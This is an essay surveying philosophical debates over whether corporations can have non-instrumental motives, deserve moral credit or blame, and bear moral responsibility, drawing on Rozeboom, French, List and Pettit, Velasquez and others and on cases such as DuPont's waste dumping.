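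A company's motive is sometimes clear. If everyone at a drug company sees nothing wrong with its sales methods but agrees to change them to avoid prosecution, the company's motive is to avoid prosecution. MacDonald thinks that a company's motives depend on facts about its people, policies and incentives, but that nobody has yet explained how.

We could instead ask which reasons made a difference. The greeting-card company would probably not have switched to recycled paper if doing so had been bad for publicity, morale and long-term value, because the two employees with moral reasons presumably had little say. That would make its motive largely instrumental. But this test can also fail, because so many people were in favour that the company might have made the same decision even if any one of their reasons had been absent. In that case, no single reason made the difference.

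### Charity and Carey

The philosopher Grant Rozeboom looks for a company's motives in its decision-making procedures rather than in its members' minds. He begins *Corporate Moral Credit* with the software company Salesforce, which responded to the 2020 Black Lives Matter protests with promises that included doubling the number of Black employees in leadership positions and spending $100 million on Black-owned businesses. Even people who thought these promises were right could suspect that Salesforce only wanted to avoid criticism. Rozeboom asks what would have to be true of the company for that suspicion to be wrong.

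Rozeboom thinks it would be easy to say whether companies deserve moral credit if credit required only a response to moral reasons, since philosophers have already described how companies can act on reasons. But he argues that credit requires more, and he compares two people, Charity and Carey, who may both help someone because that person is in need. Charity loves helping people the way others love baking bread, but she doesn't particularly care about the people she helps. Carey doesn't enjoy helping, but she helps people because she cares about them. Rozeboom thinks Carey deserves much more credit, because the people Charity helps matter to her only as occasions for doing what she likes. Charity will also make mistakes when someone would be better off without her help.

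This argument draws on P. F. Strawson's idea that gratitude and resentment respond to the goodwill or ill will that people show us. Rozeboom concludes that credit requires direct concern for the people an act affects, meaning that we consider them whether or not they matter to our other aims. He earlier defended the same view about individuals in *The Motives for Moral Credit* (2017), using the example of a man whose neighbour has asked him to be quiet after ten at night. The man is quiet, but only because he likes to read a politics blog at that hour, so he deserves no credit.

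The comparison between Charity and Carey is less decisive than Rozeboom suggests. If Charity helps mainly because she enjoys it, Arpaly could also give her less credit, since her pleasure isn't what makes helping right. If she is moved by the other person's need, it is harder to see what she lacks. Either view would deny credit to a firm that seeks only profit, because such a firm has neither an intrinsic concern for people's needs nor direct concern for the people themselves.

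### Respect and care as procedures

Goodwill normally involves feelings, which companies don't seem to have. Rozeboom replies that goodwill deserves credit because of direct concern, not feelings. He argues that people have direct concern when respect and care play certain roles in their decisions, and that a company can have it too if its procedures can play the same roles. His main examples are a company that hires contractors and a dairy company developing a new cheese.

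| What respect or care does in a person's decisions | How a company could do the same |
|---|---|
| Respect: treats other people's choices about their own lives as a reason not to interfere, and sets aside most reasons for interfering | A rule that policies must leave room for contractors' personal decisions, such as what they post on social media |
| Respect: keeps track of those choices | Surveys, focus groups and meetings |
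| Respect: gives people a say beforehand | A rule that managers must ask for contractors' views and may not ignore them without very strong reasons |
| Care: understands how an action affects people and watches for threats to their well-being | Research into whether the cheese fits a healthy diet, whether its packaging encourages overeating, and whether its suppliers pollute |
| Care: wants to remove those threats for the people's own sake | A rule against seriously considering plans that significantly harm people, unless the harm is necessary to spare others a comparable one |

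Besides having a written rule, the company has to follow it reliably and penalise at least some of the people who break it. The rule must also help to produce the good act. If the dairy had excellent rules on consumers' health but made a healthier cheese only because its marketing department asked for one, it would deserve no more credit than Kant's shopkeeper. Rozeboom allows mixed motives, though, so the dairy may also want the cheese to sell.

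How much the rules require depends on their exceptions. Rozeboom's rule about contractors lets the company restrict contractors' choices when it has no other way to pursue "very important company aims". If profit counts as such an aim, the rule may require very little. The rule about harm is much stricter, because it makes an exception only to spare other people comparable harm. If DuPont had followed it in 1984, its executives couldn't have carried on as before merely because an incinerator was expensive. But a firm that followed it on the river, where all its rivals dumped their waste, would soon have gone out of business.

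### When everyone works for the money

No employee has to share the company's concern. A manager who only wants to get paid may follow the rule about contractors as carefully as a committed colleague would, because her bonus depends on it, and may correct her colleagues for the same reason. Rozeboom takes this point from the legal philosopher Scott Shapiro, who observes that large organisations can work well even when many members feel no commitment to their goals.

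The people who adopt the rule can be just as self-interested. Rozeboom imagines a chief executive who favors it because freer contractors may have more new ideas, and a finance director who favors it because satisfied contractors are less likely to leave, which saves money. Neither acts out of respect for the contractors. But once the rule is in force, the company gives weight to contractors' choices even when this serves none of its other aims.

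So a company might have a non-instrumental motive even if everyone in it has only instrumental ones. This is the reverse of the usual suspicion that corporations turn decent people into parts of a selfish whole. It also partly answers the puzzle of the greeting-card company. If the switch to recycled paper came from a procedure that protects forests for their own sake, the seven people's reasons for supporting it would matter much less.

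Rozeboom shows only that this is possible and doesn't estimate how many companies have such procedures. Self-interested executives have little reason to keep a rule once it stops being profitable. If they review it every year and would drop it once contractor turnover no longer cost much, the company as a whole still treats the contractors as a means to profit, even though its managers follow a kinder rule between reviews. The company has direct concern for the contractors only if it would keep the rule, at least for a while, after it stopped being profitable.

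### Objections to Rozeboom

Rozeboom considers the worry that a company's concern for contractors seems accidental if nobody in the company cares about them, since its members would hardly resist a change to its procedures. He replies that the procedures are the company's motives, so changing them changes its motives. We don't usually deny people credit for a kind act just because they might have become less kind later.

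The reply works for a rule that the company might drop one day, but less well for one that it keeps only while it is profitable. Rozeboom himself compares companies that adopt good procedures under legal pressure with children who learn to respect others because their parents threaten to punish them. He says the children can deserve credit once their respect no longer depends on the threat. By the same standard, a company should deserve credit only once its procedures no longer depend on the profit that led it to adopt them. This change may come through habit, or because nobody thinks to calculate whether an old rule is still profitable. Gauthier's egoist, who chooses to become honest for selfish reasons, would have to make the same transition.

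Another objection is that a company with such rules only imitates respect. Rozeboom admits that he can't settle this, because it is part of a wider dispute about whether playing the right role in decisions is enough to make something a mental attitude. He assumes that it is. Not every rule that plays this role would earn credit, though. WeWork stopped reimbursing staff for meat, partly for the sake of their health. Rozeboom agrees that this may have shown direct concern, but of a paternalistic kind that earns little credit.

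Someone might also say that any credit should go to the people who designed the rules. Rozeboom answers that they may have lacked the good motives needed to deserve it, as the chief executive and finance director did, and that the company could replace them all without changing how it treats its contractors. This answer is convincing if a good act must always earn somebody credit, but it may earn nobody any. If seven selfish flatmates agree on a fair cleaning rota, the kitchen gets clean and each does a fair share, but we may not feel that anybody deserves thanks.

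Amy Sepinwall has argued that companies can't deserve blame because they can't feel remorse. By the same reasoning, they couldn't deserve credit if that required the ability to feel satisfaction at having done right. Rozeboom replies that a company's procedures could also play the practical role of that satisfaction. But he denies that good motives would give companies the moral standing of persons. He thinks this standing may depend partly on being vulnerable to others, for instance to their betrayal, and that companies lack the feelings that would make them vulnerable in this way.

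### Sincerity and reputation washing

Companies often advertise the good they do. Critics call this reputation washing when they suspect a company of using good deeds to look better than it is. Rozeboom (2025), in *Corporate Sincerity*, holds that a company is sincere if the values its words or actions are meant to express actually guide them by playing the right role in its decisions. A company that publicly does right must be sincere in this sense to deserve credit for it.

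Every June, Starbucks publicly supports the rights of gay and transgender people. It has lobbied the US Senate to pass the Respect for Marriage Act, but it has also sold expensive, brightly dyed drinks for the occasion, and critics accuse it of neglecting the needs of its part-time gay and transgender employees. On Rozeboom's definition, the company's sincerity depends on whether concern for these people guided the campaign or only the hope of pleasing customers did. It doesn't depend on whether the person who wrote the company's statements believed them, so the company would still be insincere if its chief executive meant every word of a speech that had no connection with how the company makes decisions.

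The definition also covers actions. Mulberry's donation to charity was insincere if he meant people to take it as a sign of generosity, but it would not have been if he had announced it as advertising.

Warren (2022), in *"Woke" Corporations and the Stigmatization of Corporate Social Initiatives*, notes that critics speak of "woke washing" when a company's social initiatives seem inconsistent with its practices or values. Inconsistency is useful evidence of insincerity, but it can mislead, because a company, like a person, can be sincere about one principle and betray another. When Hobby Lobby asked for a religious exemption from insuring certain contraceptives, critics pointed out that it had spent years smuggling historical artefacts out of Iraq, which conflicts with the biblical rule against theft. Its supporters could point to its donations to religious charities and its closing every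 Sunday, which presumably costs it sales.

### Whether motives matter if the conduct is right

In *What's the Matter with Business Ethics?* (1993), Andrew Stark criticised writers on business for worrying so much about motives. *The Anti-Egoist Perspective in Business Ethics and its Anti-Business Manifestations* (Svanberg and Svanberg, 2022) reports his finding that many of them thought a motive could not be both altruistic and self-interested. One held that a business that is ethical because being ethical may increase its profits acts "for entirely the wrong reason". On this view, managers can be ethical only by acting for reasons unrelated to business, and Stark doubted that this advice was much use to them.

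Svanberg and Svanberg, who are sympathetic to a form of egoism, examined thirty books on business ethics and concluded that the field had become even more hostile to the profit motive. *What Should Business Ethics Be* (2016) discusses the related complaint that moral theories are impractical if they condemn business people's ordinary motives, and finds it unclear why this should count against those theories. A theory could be correct even if managers found it discouraging.

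Stark's criticism is strong against the demand for pure motives, since a manager who finds a safer process that also saves money shouldn't have to wish it were more expensive. But Arpaly and Rozeboom don't make this demand. Arpaly thinks her more and less devoted donors all deserve some praise, and Rozeboom requires only that concern for others be among the things that guide the company. Stark's position is also attractive because results matter more than credit to most of the people a company affects.

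The usual reason for asking about a company's motives is that they help predict what it will do when its incentives change. Regulators need such predictions to choose their methods. As MacDonald points out, moral persuasion may work on a company with moral concerns, and the threat of bad publicity on one that fears it, while a company that cares only about money needs fines or tax rebates. Customers also have reason to ask about motives when these affect the quality of a product they can't easily check. Evidence of motives is often poor, though. Press releases may have little to do with the truth, and even senior managers tend to assume that the company's reasons were their own. A company's motives may also change as it pursues a good cause for gain. Common Cause Foundation's *Instrumental use erodes sacred values* cites research which found that using social values mainly for profit or reputation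 can weaken people's commitment to them.

Motives matter for more than predicting behaviour, because Arpaly's shopkeeper would deserve no credit even if his incentives never changed. Whether a company deserves credit for what it has done is a separate question from whether to trust what it will do next, though Rozeboom tends to treat the two together. In his last example, a paper company called Papyrus agrees to pay for dredging a river it had helped pollute, and keeps its promise even when the work costs more than expected. If Papyrus only wanted a better local reputation for recruiting staff, Rozeboom thinks the campaigner who organised the cleanup should stay nearly as wary of it as before. If its procedures showed direct concern for the people who live near the river, she could trust it much more freely as a partner.

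But Rozeboom also holds that a company's credit doesn't depend on how easily its motives could change. That clearly matters for trust, because a new board could abolish Papyrus's procedures within a year. So the campaigner could give the company full credit for the river and still sensibly ask for a written contract before the next project.

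## Whether a firm can be morally responsible

Giving Papyrus full credit for the river, or blaming DuPont, assumes that a company can be morally responsible for what it does. Some philosophers think only the people who work for a company can deserve credit or blame.

In *The Conversable, Responsible Corporation*, the philosopher Philip Pettit contrasts this kind of responsibility with two weaker ones. When we call a hurricane responsible for a damaged roof, we mean only that it caused the damage. When we scold a dog for wetting the carpet, we are training it. Training a person this way tends to fail once they notice. When we hold people responsible, we give them reasons that we expect them to understand, and we can do this openly.

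A court can make a company pay without deciding whether the company is morally responsible. Caulfield and Laufer give the example of a customer who slips on a floor that an employee has mopped carelessly. The company owes compensation even if it trained its staff with great care, much as parents may have to pay for what their children break.

### French's decision structure

In *The Corporation as a Moral Person* (1979), Peter French argued that a company can have intentions because it has an internal decision structure. This structure includes an organisation chart, which sets out who may decide what, and rules for recognising when a decision belongs to the company. Some of these rules are procedural, such as those for board votes, and others come from the company's established policies.

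French gives the example of Gulf Oil executives voting to join an international uranium cartel. Each executive may have had private reasons for voting that way, such as the hope of promotion. But if they held the right posts, followed the right procedure and acted in line with company policy, their votes also counted as Gulf Oil joining the cartel for its own reasons. In the same way, the rules of chess can make pushing a piece of wood across a board count as checkmate. A junior clerk who signed the agreement on company notepaper would not have committed Gulf Oil to it.

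*Zombies Incorporated* explains that French's account fits a common theory of action. On that theory, an agent acts when a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it together cause what the agent does. A company's policies can supply the desire, and the reports its executives rely on can supply the belief. French first concluded that companies were moral persons but later gave up that version of his view. Many philosophers now ask whether companies are moral agents without asking whether they are persons.

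Medieval writers argued about what kind of person an organisation could be. In a document of 1246 addressed to the University of Paris, Pope Innocent IV described organisations as fabricated persons and insisted that nobody could excommunicate them. According to Pettit, theologians generally took this to mean that an organisation is only a fictional person, while lawyers took it to mean that an organisation is a real person, made by humans, that has no immortal soul but can still face earthly penalties.

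We can use French's structure to tell which acts belong to a company, but not whether the company does any thinking. A board could adopt a rule to decide by coin toss whether to join a cartel, and the result would count as the company's decision even though no reasoning led to it. If a founder decides everything, the structure only attributes the founder's decisions to the company. Hobbes thought that every organisation could speak and act through its representatives, but had no mind of its own and relied on a ruler or a majority vote to make its decisions.

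### When majorities contradict themselves

Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that majority voting can't give a group a mind, because it can produce contradictions. Suppose three workers who jointly own a workshop have to decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a device that protects them from electric shocks. They agree that they should buy it only if the danger is serious, the device would work and they can bear the loss of pay.

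| | Is the danger serious? | Would the device work? | Is the loss of pay bearable? | Should we buy the device? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker A | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Worker B | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Worker C | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Although each worker's answers are consistent, the majority's answers conflict, because the workshop accepts every reason for buying the device and then unanimously declines to buy it. Pettit calls this a discursive dilemma. It needn't be rare. If three people answered the first three questions by tossing coins, and each drew the right conclusion from their own answers, the majority's answers would conflict about 8 percent of the time.

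List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no procedure for combining members' opinions can guarantee a complete and consistent set of answers if it gives every member equal weight, treats every question the same way and accepts any consistent opinions. A group that wants to be consistent therefore has to give up one of these conditions at least some of the time.

The workshop has good reason to be consistent, because suppliers and lenders will not rely on an organisation that contradicts itself. Pettit suggests that members could check after each vote whether the result fits what the group has already accepted, and look for a compromise if it doesn't. The workers might buy the device, although all three think they shouldn't, or they might record that the danger is not serious, although two think it is. Either way, the workshop then holds a view that most of its members reject.

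An organisation that forms judgments and aims through its procedures, and acts on them, is a group agent. Pettit's standard for agency in general is low enough for a simple robot to meet. He imagines a small robot that detects fallen bottles on a table and sets them upright. It is an agent because it has a purpose, represents its surroundings fairly reliably, and acts on those representations to achieve the purpose. Companies do all this too, but unlike the robot they can also speak for themselves.

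Speaking for yourself is different from reporting on someone else's state of mind. If I tell you that a colleague intends to come to dinner and she stays at home, I can say that I misread her intentions. If I tell you that I intend to come and then don't, I can say that I changed my mind, but I can hardly say that I misread my own intentions. If I promise to come, I also give up the excuse that I changed my mind. When a company's authorised officers agree to repay a loan, they commit the company in the same way. Shareholders who dislike the loan can't reply that the officers were mistaken about what the company intended. Pettit calls agents that can commit themselves like this "conversable", and argues that they are fit to be held responsible.

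Some critics answer that the members' tactics explain more than the group's judgments do. Suppose that the workers settle the first three questions by majority and then do whatever follows from the answers. They would buy the device if everyone voted sincerely, but Worker A, who thinks it useless, can prevent this by pretending to think that the danger is slight. Workers A and B then outvote Worker C on the danger. A's tactics explain why the workshop has come to this view, and its official reasoning would only mislead us. But List and Pettit's argument requires only that a group can hold and act on a judgment that most of its members don't share, not that the judgment arises independently of them. A's trick is another way to produce such a judgment.

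The argument also fits large firms better than firms where one person makes every decision. In a one-person firm, the company's mind is hard to tell apart from that person's. Large firms usually divide decisions among boards, committees and departments, so the company's position can more easily differ from that of any individual.

### Three conditions for responsibility

List and Pettit hold that any agent is fit to be held responsible for a choice if it meets three conditions:

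- The choice is morally significant, because one option may be right and another wrong.
- The agent has the understanding and the evidence it needs to judge which is which.
- The agent has the control it needs to choose between the options.

Pettit compares these conditions to the traditional catechism's requirements for serious sin, which were grave matter, full knowledge and full consent.

DuPont's decision in 1984 clearly meets the first condition, since it affected what the plant's neighbours drank. The company also had evidence that PFOA was dangerous, and its medical and legal departments could have explained why that mattered. The executives at the meeting could have ordered an incinerator. It is harder to say whether a company can understand that poisoning people is wrong, and not only that it is expensive.

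A company's control over its acts is puzzling because employees perform all of them. If a plant manager controls the valve that releases the waste, the company doesn't seem to have anything left to control. List and Pettit reply with the example of a closed flask that breaks when the water in it boils. A particular molecule may crack the glass, but boiling makes it almost certain that some molecule will. A company's policy can similarly make it almost certain that somebody will open the valve, since the company can replace a manager who refuses. The company can therefore control whether anyone opens the valve, even though each manager controls his own actions.

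The flask comparison shows how a company and an employee can both have control, but boiling water isn't to blame for breaking the glass. It therefore helps with the third condition, but the second remains as difficult as before.

### The case against corporate responsibility

Manuel Velasquez gave the classic argument against French in *Why Corporations Are Not Morally Responsible for Anything They Do* (1983). He held that people are morally responsible for an act when they form an intention and carry it out through bodily movements they directly control. A company has no body of its own. Its employees perform the acts, and the company doesn't directly control their movements, because each of them can refuse. Responsibility therefore belongs to the people who planned and performed the act, jointly if there were several. Velasquez also worried that blaming companies would lead people to neglect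 justice for individuals.

Velasquez's condition can allow that a gangster who orders a murder is responsible for it, although someone else pulls the trigger, because the gangster gives the order himself. A company needs a person even to give the order, so Velasquez can insist that every corporate act starts with somebody's free choice. List and Pettit could agree and still point out that none of the workers chose the workshop's combination of views. Velasquez might reply that the workers chose how to vote and are responsible for using a procedure that could produce that combination.

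David Rönnegard argued in 2013 that companies' lack of autonomy is enough to rule out corporate moral agency. A moral agent has to be able to choose its own intentions, and people choose a company's intentions for it. One difficulty with this argument is that parents and teachers also shape people's values. Still, most people eventually run their own lives, while a company never becomes independent of the people who run it. Rönnegard's argument is strongest for a company with a dominant owner, and weaker where directors and managers inherit policies that none of them would have chosen.

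In a 2012 paper, John Hasnas argues that the only practical point of calling companies morally responsible would be to justify punishing the company as a whole. Victims can already receive compensation without it, as the customer on the wet floor does, and regulators can already set rules. Hasnas considers such punishment unacceptable because it falls on shareholders and workers who did nothing wrong. Caulfield and Laufer don't go this far, since a theory's effects on society don't determine whether it is true. Hasnas's argument also leaves out a use of blame that needn't involve punishment. People near the plant in West Virginia could reasonably want DuPont to admit that it had wronged them, as well as to pay their medical bills.

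In 2018 Hasnas raised another problem for Pettit. Many people accept that everyone affected by a government's decisions should have a say in that government. If companies are agents with interests of their own, this principle seems to give them the right to vote. A reader who finds that absurd may conclude that companies aren't such agents, but could instead reject the principle or restrict it to human beings.

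### Firms without experiences

*Zombies Incorporated* develops a similar argument without relying on voting rights. In one example, a president has to settle a wage dispute in which the workers want a 5 percent rise and the employers want to invest the money. Either result would satisfy equally strong desires and have the same long-term effects on profits, jobs and the economy. The president should obviously favour the workers. In another example, an energy company pollutes more than its share and spreads false claims about climate change. A government may break up the company or close it down, but nobody thinks that a government may kill or mutilate a driver who causes the same damage and spreads the same claims.

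The proposed explanation is that companies have no experiences. In philosophy, a zombie is an imaginary being that is physically just like a person but feels nothing. A company resembles one because it processes information and pursues goals but feels nothing when it is broken up. *Zombies Incorporated* adds that a real belief or desire must be one that somebody could experience, so companies only mimic agents.

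A few philosophers think that companies might have experiences. Eric Schwitzgebel argues that if consciousness depends on how matter is organised, some large groups of people may well be conscious. *Zombies Incorporated* replies that a theory with this result is probably false. That reply is reasonable because the result is so surprising, but it does not independently explain why people are conscious and companies are not.

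The two examples are better evidence about what we owe companies than about what companies owe us. As *Zombies Incorporated* acknowledges, a company's low moral status leaves open whether it could have the abilities that praise and blame require. To conclude that it couldn't, we would need a reason to think those abilities depend on experience.

Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, argues that moral agents do not need feelings. She considers four abilities that a moral agent needs: acting, possessing moral concepts, responding to moral reasons and understanding morality. Beliefs, desires and intentions can all lead to action without any particular feeling. Someone who packs a passport for a trip to Zurich relies on the belief that Switzerland is a country, but need not feel anything in holding it. Someone can also want a marker to write on a whiteboard without feeling any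 longing. Feelings aren't enough for moral agency either. Toddlers have feelings and can act, but Semler does not count them as moral agents because they lack moral concepts.

Semler defends the possibility of moral agents that contain no consciousness at all, such as a very sophisticated robot. Companies are an easier case because, as she notes, even someone who thinks that moral agency requires consciousness could say that a company's members supply it. But her argument implies only that a company without feelings could be a moral agent if it had the four abilities, not that companies have them.

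In *Corporate Crocodile Tears?* (2017), Gunnar Björnsson and Kendy Hess argue that a firm can be morally responsible. Blame seems pointless if its target can't feel guilty, and Sepinwall's argument about remorse rests on the same idea. Björnsson and Hess reply that a company can have states that function as guilt does. It might recognise that it has done wrong, treat this as serious whatever the consequences for itself, make amends and change the practices that led to the wrong. The title refers to the suspicion that a company's guilt is a performance. If DuPont had apologised only when its lawyers thought an apology would lower the damages, nothing in the company would have functioned as guilt. Whether a company can be morally responsible therefore depends on whether it can treat a wrong as a reason to act when doing so is unprofitable.

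### The dilemma for the instrumental firm

A vaccine maker that responds only to profit can't treat patients' safety as a reason in itself. Telling it that contamination is wrong would have no more effect than telling a thermostat that the room is too cold for the baby. We might reform or dissolve the firm, but blaming it would make little sense. If a firm can treat safety as a reason in itself, blame makes sense, but the firm is no longer merely instrumental. So it seems that nothing could be both a purely instrumental agent and a moral one.

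The dilemma is less damaging once we distinguish the reasons an agent can respond to from the reasons it does respond to. Kant's shopkeeper charges fair prices for selfish reasons, but he could have charged them because honesty required it, and we hold him responsible because he had that ability. He is a moral agent who acts instrumentally. A company might be in the same position if its rules allowed managers to refuse a profitable but harmful plan and they never refused one.

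The case is different if the company's structure prevents them. Imagine a firm whose charter forbids anything that lowers profits, whose computers flag every such decision, and whose directors dismiss anyone who makes one. Its managers may be decent, but their decency never affects what the company does. If this firm has no way to change its charter, it has lost the ability itself, and the dilemma applies in full.

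Pettit rejects this defence. He imagines a car maker that says it can't judge whether hiding a fatal defect is wrong. He argues that the company contradicts itself, because it must have the concept of wrongness to say this. That doesn't follow, because a colour-blind man can say without contradiction that he can't tell red from green. He has learned from other people how to use the words, and a company's lawyers could learn to use the word "wrong" in the same way.

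Pettit does better against a car maker that says it can recognise wrongdoing but can't control its staff. He argues that if it can form policies, it can set up the discipline needed to carry them out. It may need time to do this, which could excuse a first or second failure but not a long series. Nor is a company excused because a fault in its workings, such as a warning that never reached the board, caused a failure. Pettit points out that a person's failures may come down to a misfiring in the brain, and that if every such cause counted as an excuse, nobody would ever be to blame. Blame is meant to make agents live up to standards that they can meet.

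He does excuse agents who couldn't have avoided their ignorance, or who faced pressure that only a hero would resist. The second excuse could cover a small firm on the river whose rivals all dump their waste, but not DuPont, which could have paid for an incinerator out of its Teflon profits.

#### The corporation as psychopath

In *The Corporation* (2004), the legal scholar Joel Bakan compared corporations to psychopaths. Because the law makes them put their own interests first, he argued, they manipulate people, feel no remorse and ignore the harm they do unless it threatens them. He drew on the psychologist Robert Hare, who developed a widely used checklist for psychopathy. Hare later objected to calling corporations in general psychopathic on the basis of a few carefully chosen examples.

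Bakan compared corporations to psychopaths to condemn them, but the comparison can also be used to excuse them. Philosophers disagree about whether psychopaths are fully responsible, because some may understand moral rules only as rules that other people enforce. Semler suggests that having moral concepts involves at least being able to distinguish moral norms from merely conventional ones. The profit-only firm in the model of deterrence doesn't make this distinction, because it weighs a ban on poisoning rivers in the same way as a deadline for filing accounts. If a firm can't make the distinction, it fails Semler's test, and we should protect ourselves from it rather than blame it.

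A company can recover from this condition more easily than a psychopath can. Its board can decide tomorrow to stop releasing chemicals it believes to be harmful, whereas no such decision can give a person a conscience. Bakan himself thought that the people who run corporations are often decent in private life. If these directors know what the company's rules lead to and can change them, the company has a better claim to the ability that the psychopath may lack.

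#### Amoral groups

Frank Hindriks argued in *Collective Agency: Moral and Amoral* (2018) that a group can be an agent without being a moral agent. This makes one side of the dilemma easier to accept. A firm that can only pursue profit would be an amoral agent, like Pettit's robot. It would still have goals, form judgments and do harm, but it wouldn't deserve blame.

The people who built a firm might be responsible for what it does. Someone who trains a dog to attack strangers is still to blame even though the dog knows no better. Founders who design a company to ignore every reason except profit are in a similar position, as are directors who could change it and prefer not to. The argument is weaker for an old company with thousands of shareholders, where the founders are dead and each shareholder's vote makes almost no difference.

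#### Blame that creates responsibility

Pettit has also suggested that holding organisations responsible can help make them responsible. Parents often treat teenagers as slightly more responsible than they are, and the teenagers become more responsible as a result. *Zombies Incorporated* recommends something similar for companies. We may blame a child for eating sweets the child couldn't resist, because this may improve the child's later behaviour. Such blame is a kind of bluff, and we could have practical reasons to bluff companies too.

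How well this works depends on how the blame reaches the company. A firm that considers only profit treats public anger as a sign that sales will fall, so it learns from criticism as the dog learns from scolding, which is training by Pettit's own account. But the company's employees also hear the criticism, and some of them may press for a rule against dumping because they are ashamed. If the rule outlasts the anger, the company has gained a new ability. Rozeboom's point that procedures can carry a company's concern for others helps explain this.

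Even when treating a company as responsible makes it more responsible, that doesn't justify the original blame. Learning to be careful at eighteen doesn't make a teenager any more responsible for what they did at fourteen. If DuPont couldn't respond to moral reasons in 1984, a reformed DuPont would be responsible for its later conduct but not for the decision to keep polluting. Pettit's argument gives the public a reason to treat companies as responsible, but to show that a company deserved blame at the time, he needs his other argument, that it was already able to judge and to act on its judgment.

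That will often be true in practice. When DuPont's executives dismissed the objections they expected from the company's doctors and lawyers, they seem to have failed to use an ability the company had.

### Sharing the blame

Pettit argues that we should be able to blame companies as well as the people in them, because those people often have good excuses. Employees may not have known the effects of their actions, may have followed long-established practice, or may have feared for their jobs. If we excuse them all and can't blame the company, there may be nobody to blame for a serious wrong. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. Pettit worries that people could exploit such gaps by forming companies to do profitable harm with little risk of blame.

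The workshop shows how a gap might arise without bad intentions. Suppose that the workers vote only on whether to buy the device, and they reject it. A visiting apprentice then dies of an electric shock. Worker A honestly doubted that the device would work, B doubted that the danger was serious, and C doubted that they could bear the cost. If each doubt was reasonable, each worker has some excuse. But a majority of the workers accepted each of these three claims, so the workshop as a whole had every reason to buy the device. List (2019), in *Group Responsibility*, defends the general claim that a group's responsibility doesn't reduce to the responsibility of its members.

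An opponent can say that the workers were negligent in not comparing their reasons before they voted. Each of them would then be responsible for something, which would close the gap in this case. This objection is less convincing for a company with fifty departments, where there may be no single employee able to notice inconsistencies between departments.

Philosophers have argued about such cases since the 1980s. Garrett (1989) attacked the view, which French and Patricia Werhane had both defended, that some corporate responsibility can't be divided among individuals even in principle. Garrett argued that juries' possible reluctance to convict managers who had no vicious intentions is a legal difficulty, and that the managers can still share the moral responsibility. Werhane answered that if we can't trace a practice to the people who created it, we have to hold the company responsible,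 or both the company and its members will escape responsibility.

Caulfield and Laufer regard Werhane's answer as a clear case of theorising for convenience. They say Werhane assumes that somebody must be responsible, then adjusts the theory of what companies are to fit that assumption. They make the same complaint about Pettit's use of responsibility gaps. They criticise Kenneth Goodpaster more harshly. He defended treating companies as if they had consciences, partly on the ground that managers and researchers already find it useful to attribute goals and strategies to them.

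The complaint is a fair objection to the argument from gaps, since some terrible events are nobody's fault, even when people want someone to blame. But it doesn't affect Pettit's main argument, which is that companies are fit to be held responsible if they can form judgments, commit themselves and act accordingly, whether or not there would otherwise be a gap in responsibility. To answer that argument, sceptics have to show that companies lack one of these abilities.

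Caulfield and Laufer recommend asking first what duties a company has before anything goes wrong, and whether it can fulfil them. Suppose that people near a chemical plant have a right to know what is in their water. Somebody then has a duty to tell them. If companies can't have duties, this one must belong to particular managers, and it becomes unclear who has it after they retire. An advantage of treating companies as responsible is that the duty continues through every change of staff, though a sceptic could answer that each new manager takes it on with the job.

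Similar questions arise about computer systems that act without close human control. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, compares these systems with group agents, since both are non-human agents that pursue goals and can affect the social world. He asks whether people are always responsible for what such systems do, or whether the systems could bear responsibility themselves. He considers responsibility gaps serious enough to justify limiting the use of such systems in high-stakes settings. Da Silva (2022), in *Autonomous artificial intelligence and liability*, objects that requiring the systems to be "moral" asks too much and argues that there are other ways to check their quality.

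Blaming a company doesn't have to mean blaming its members less. If two people push a car off a cliff together, each can be fully to blame. Pettit holds that an employee who could have refused to take part in a wrong is responsible for taking part, and that the company is responsible for procedures that made the wrong likely.

But people may not reason like this. In *The Group-Member Mind Trade-Off* (2012), the psychologists Adam Waytz and Liane Young reported that the more of a mind people attribute to a group, the less they tend to attribute to its individual members. If people assign blame where they see a mind, talking about the company's decisions could lead them to put less blame on the people who made them. This remains possible despite the experiments in which people said that a board had intentionally harmed the environment, because the researchers didn't ask how much blame each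 director deserved. This tendency wouldn't be evidence that companies can't be responsible, but it gives some support to Velasquez's worry about justice for individuals. Anyone who blames DuPont can guard against it by also naming the business heads who met in May 1984.
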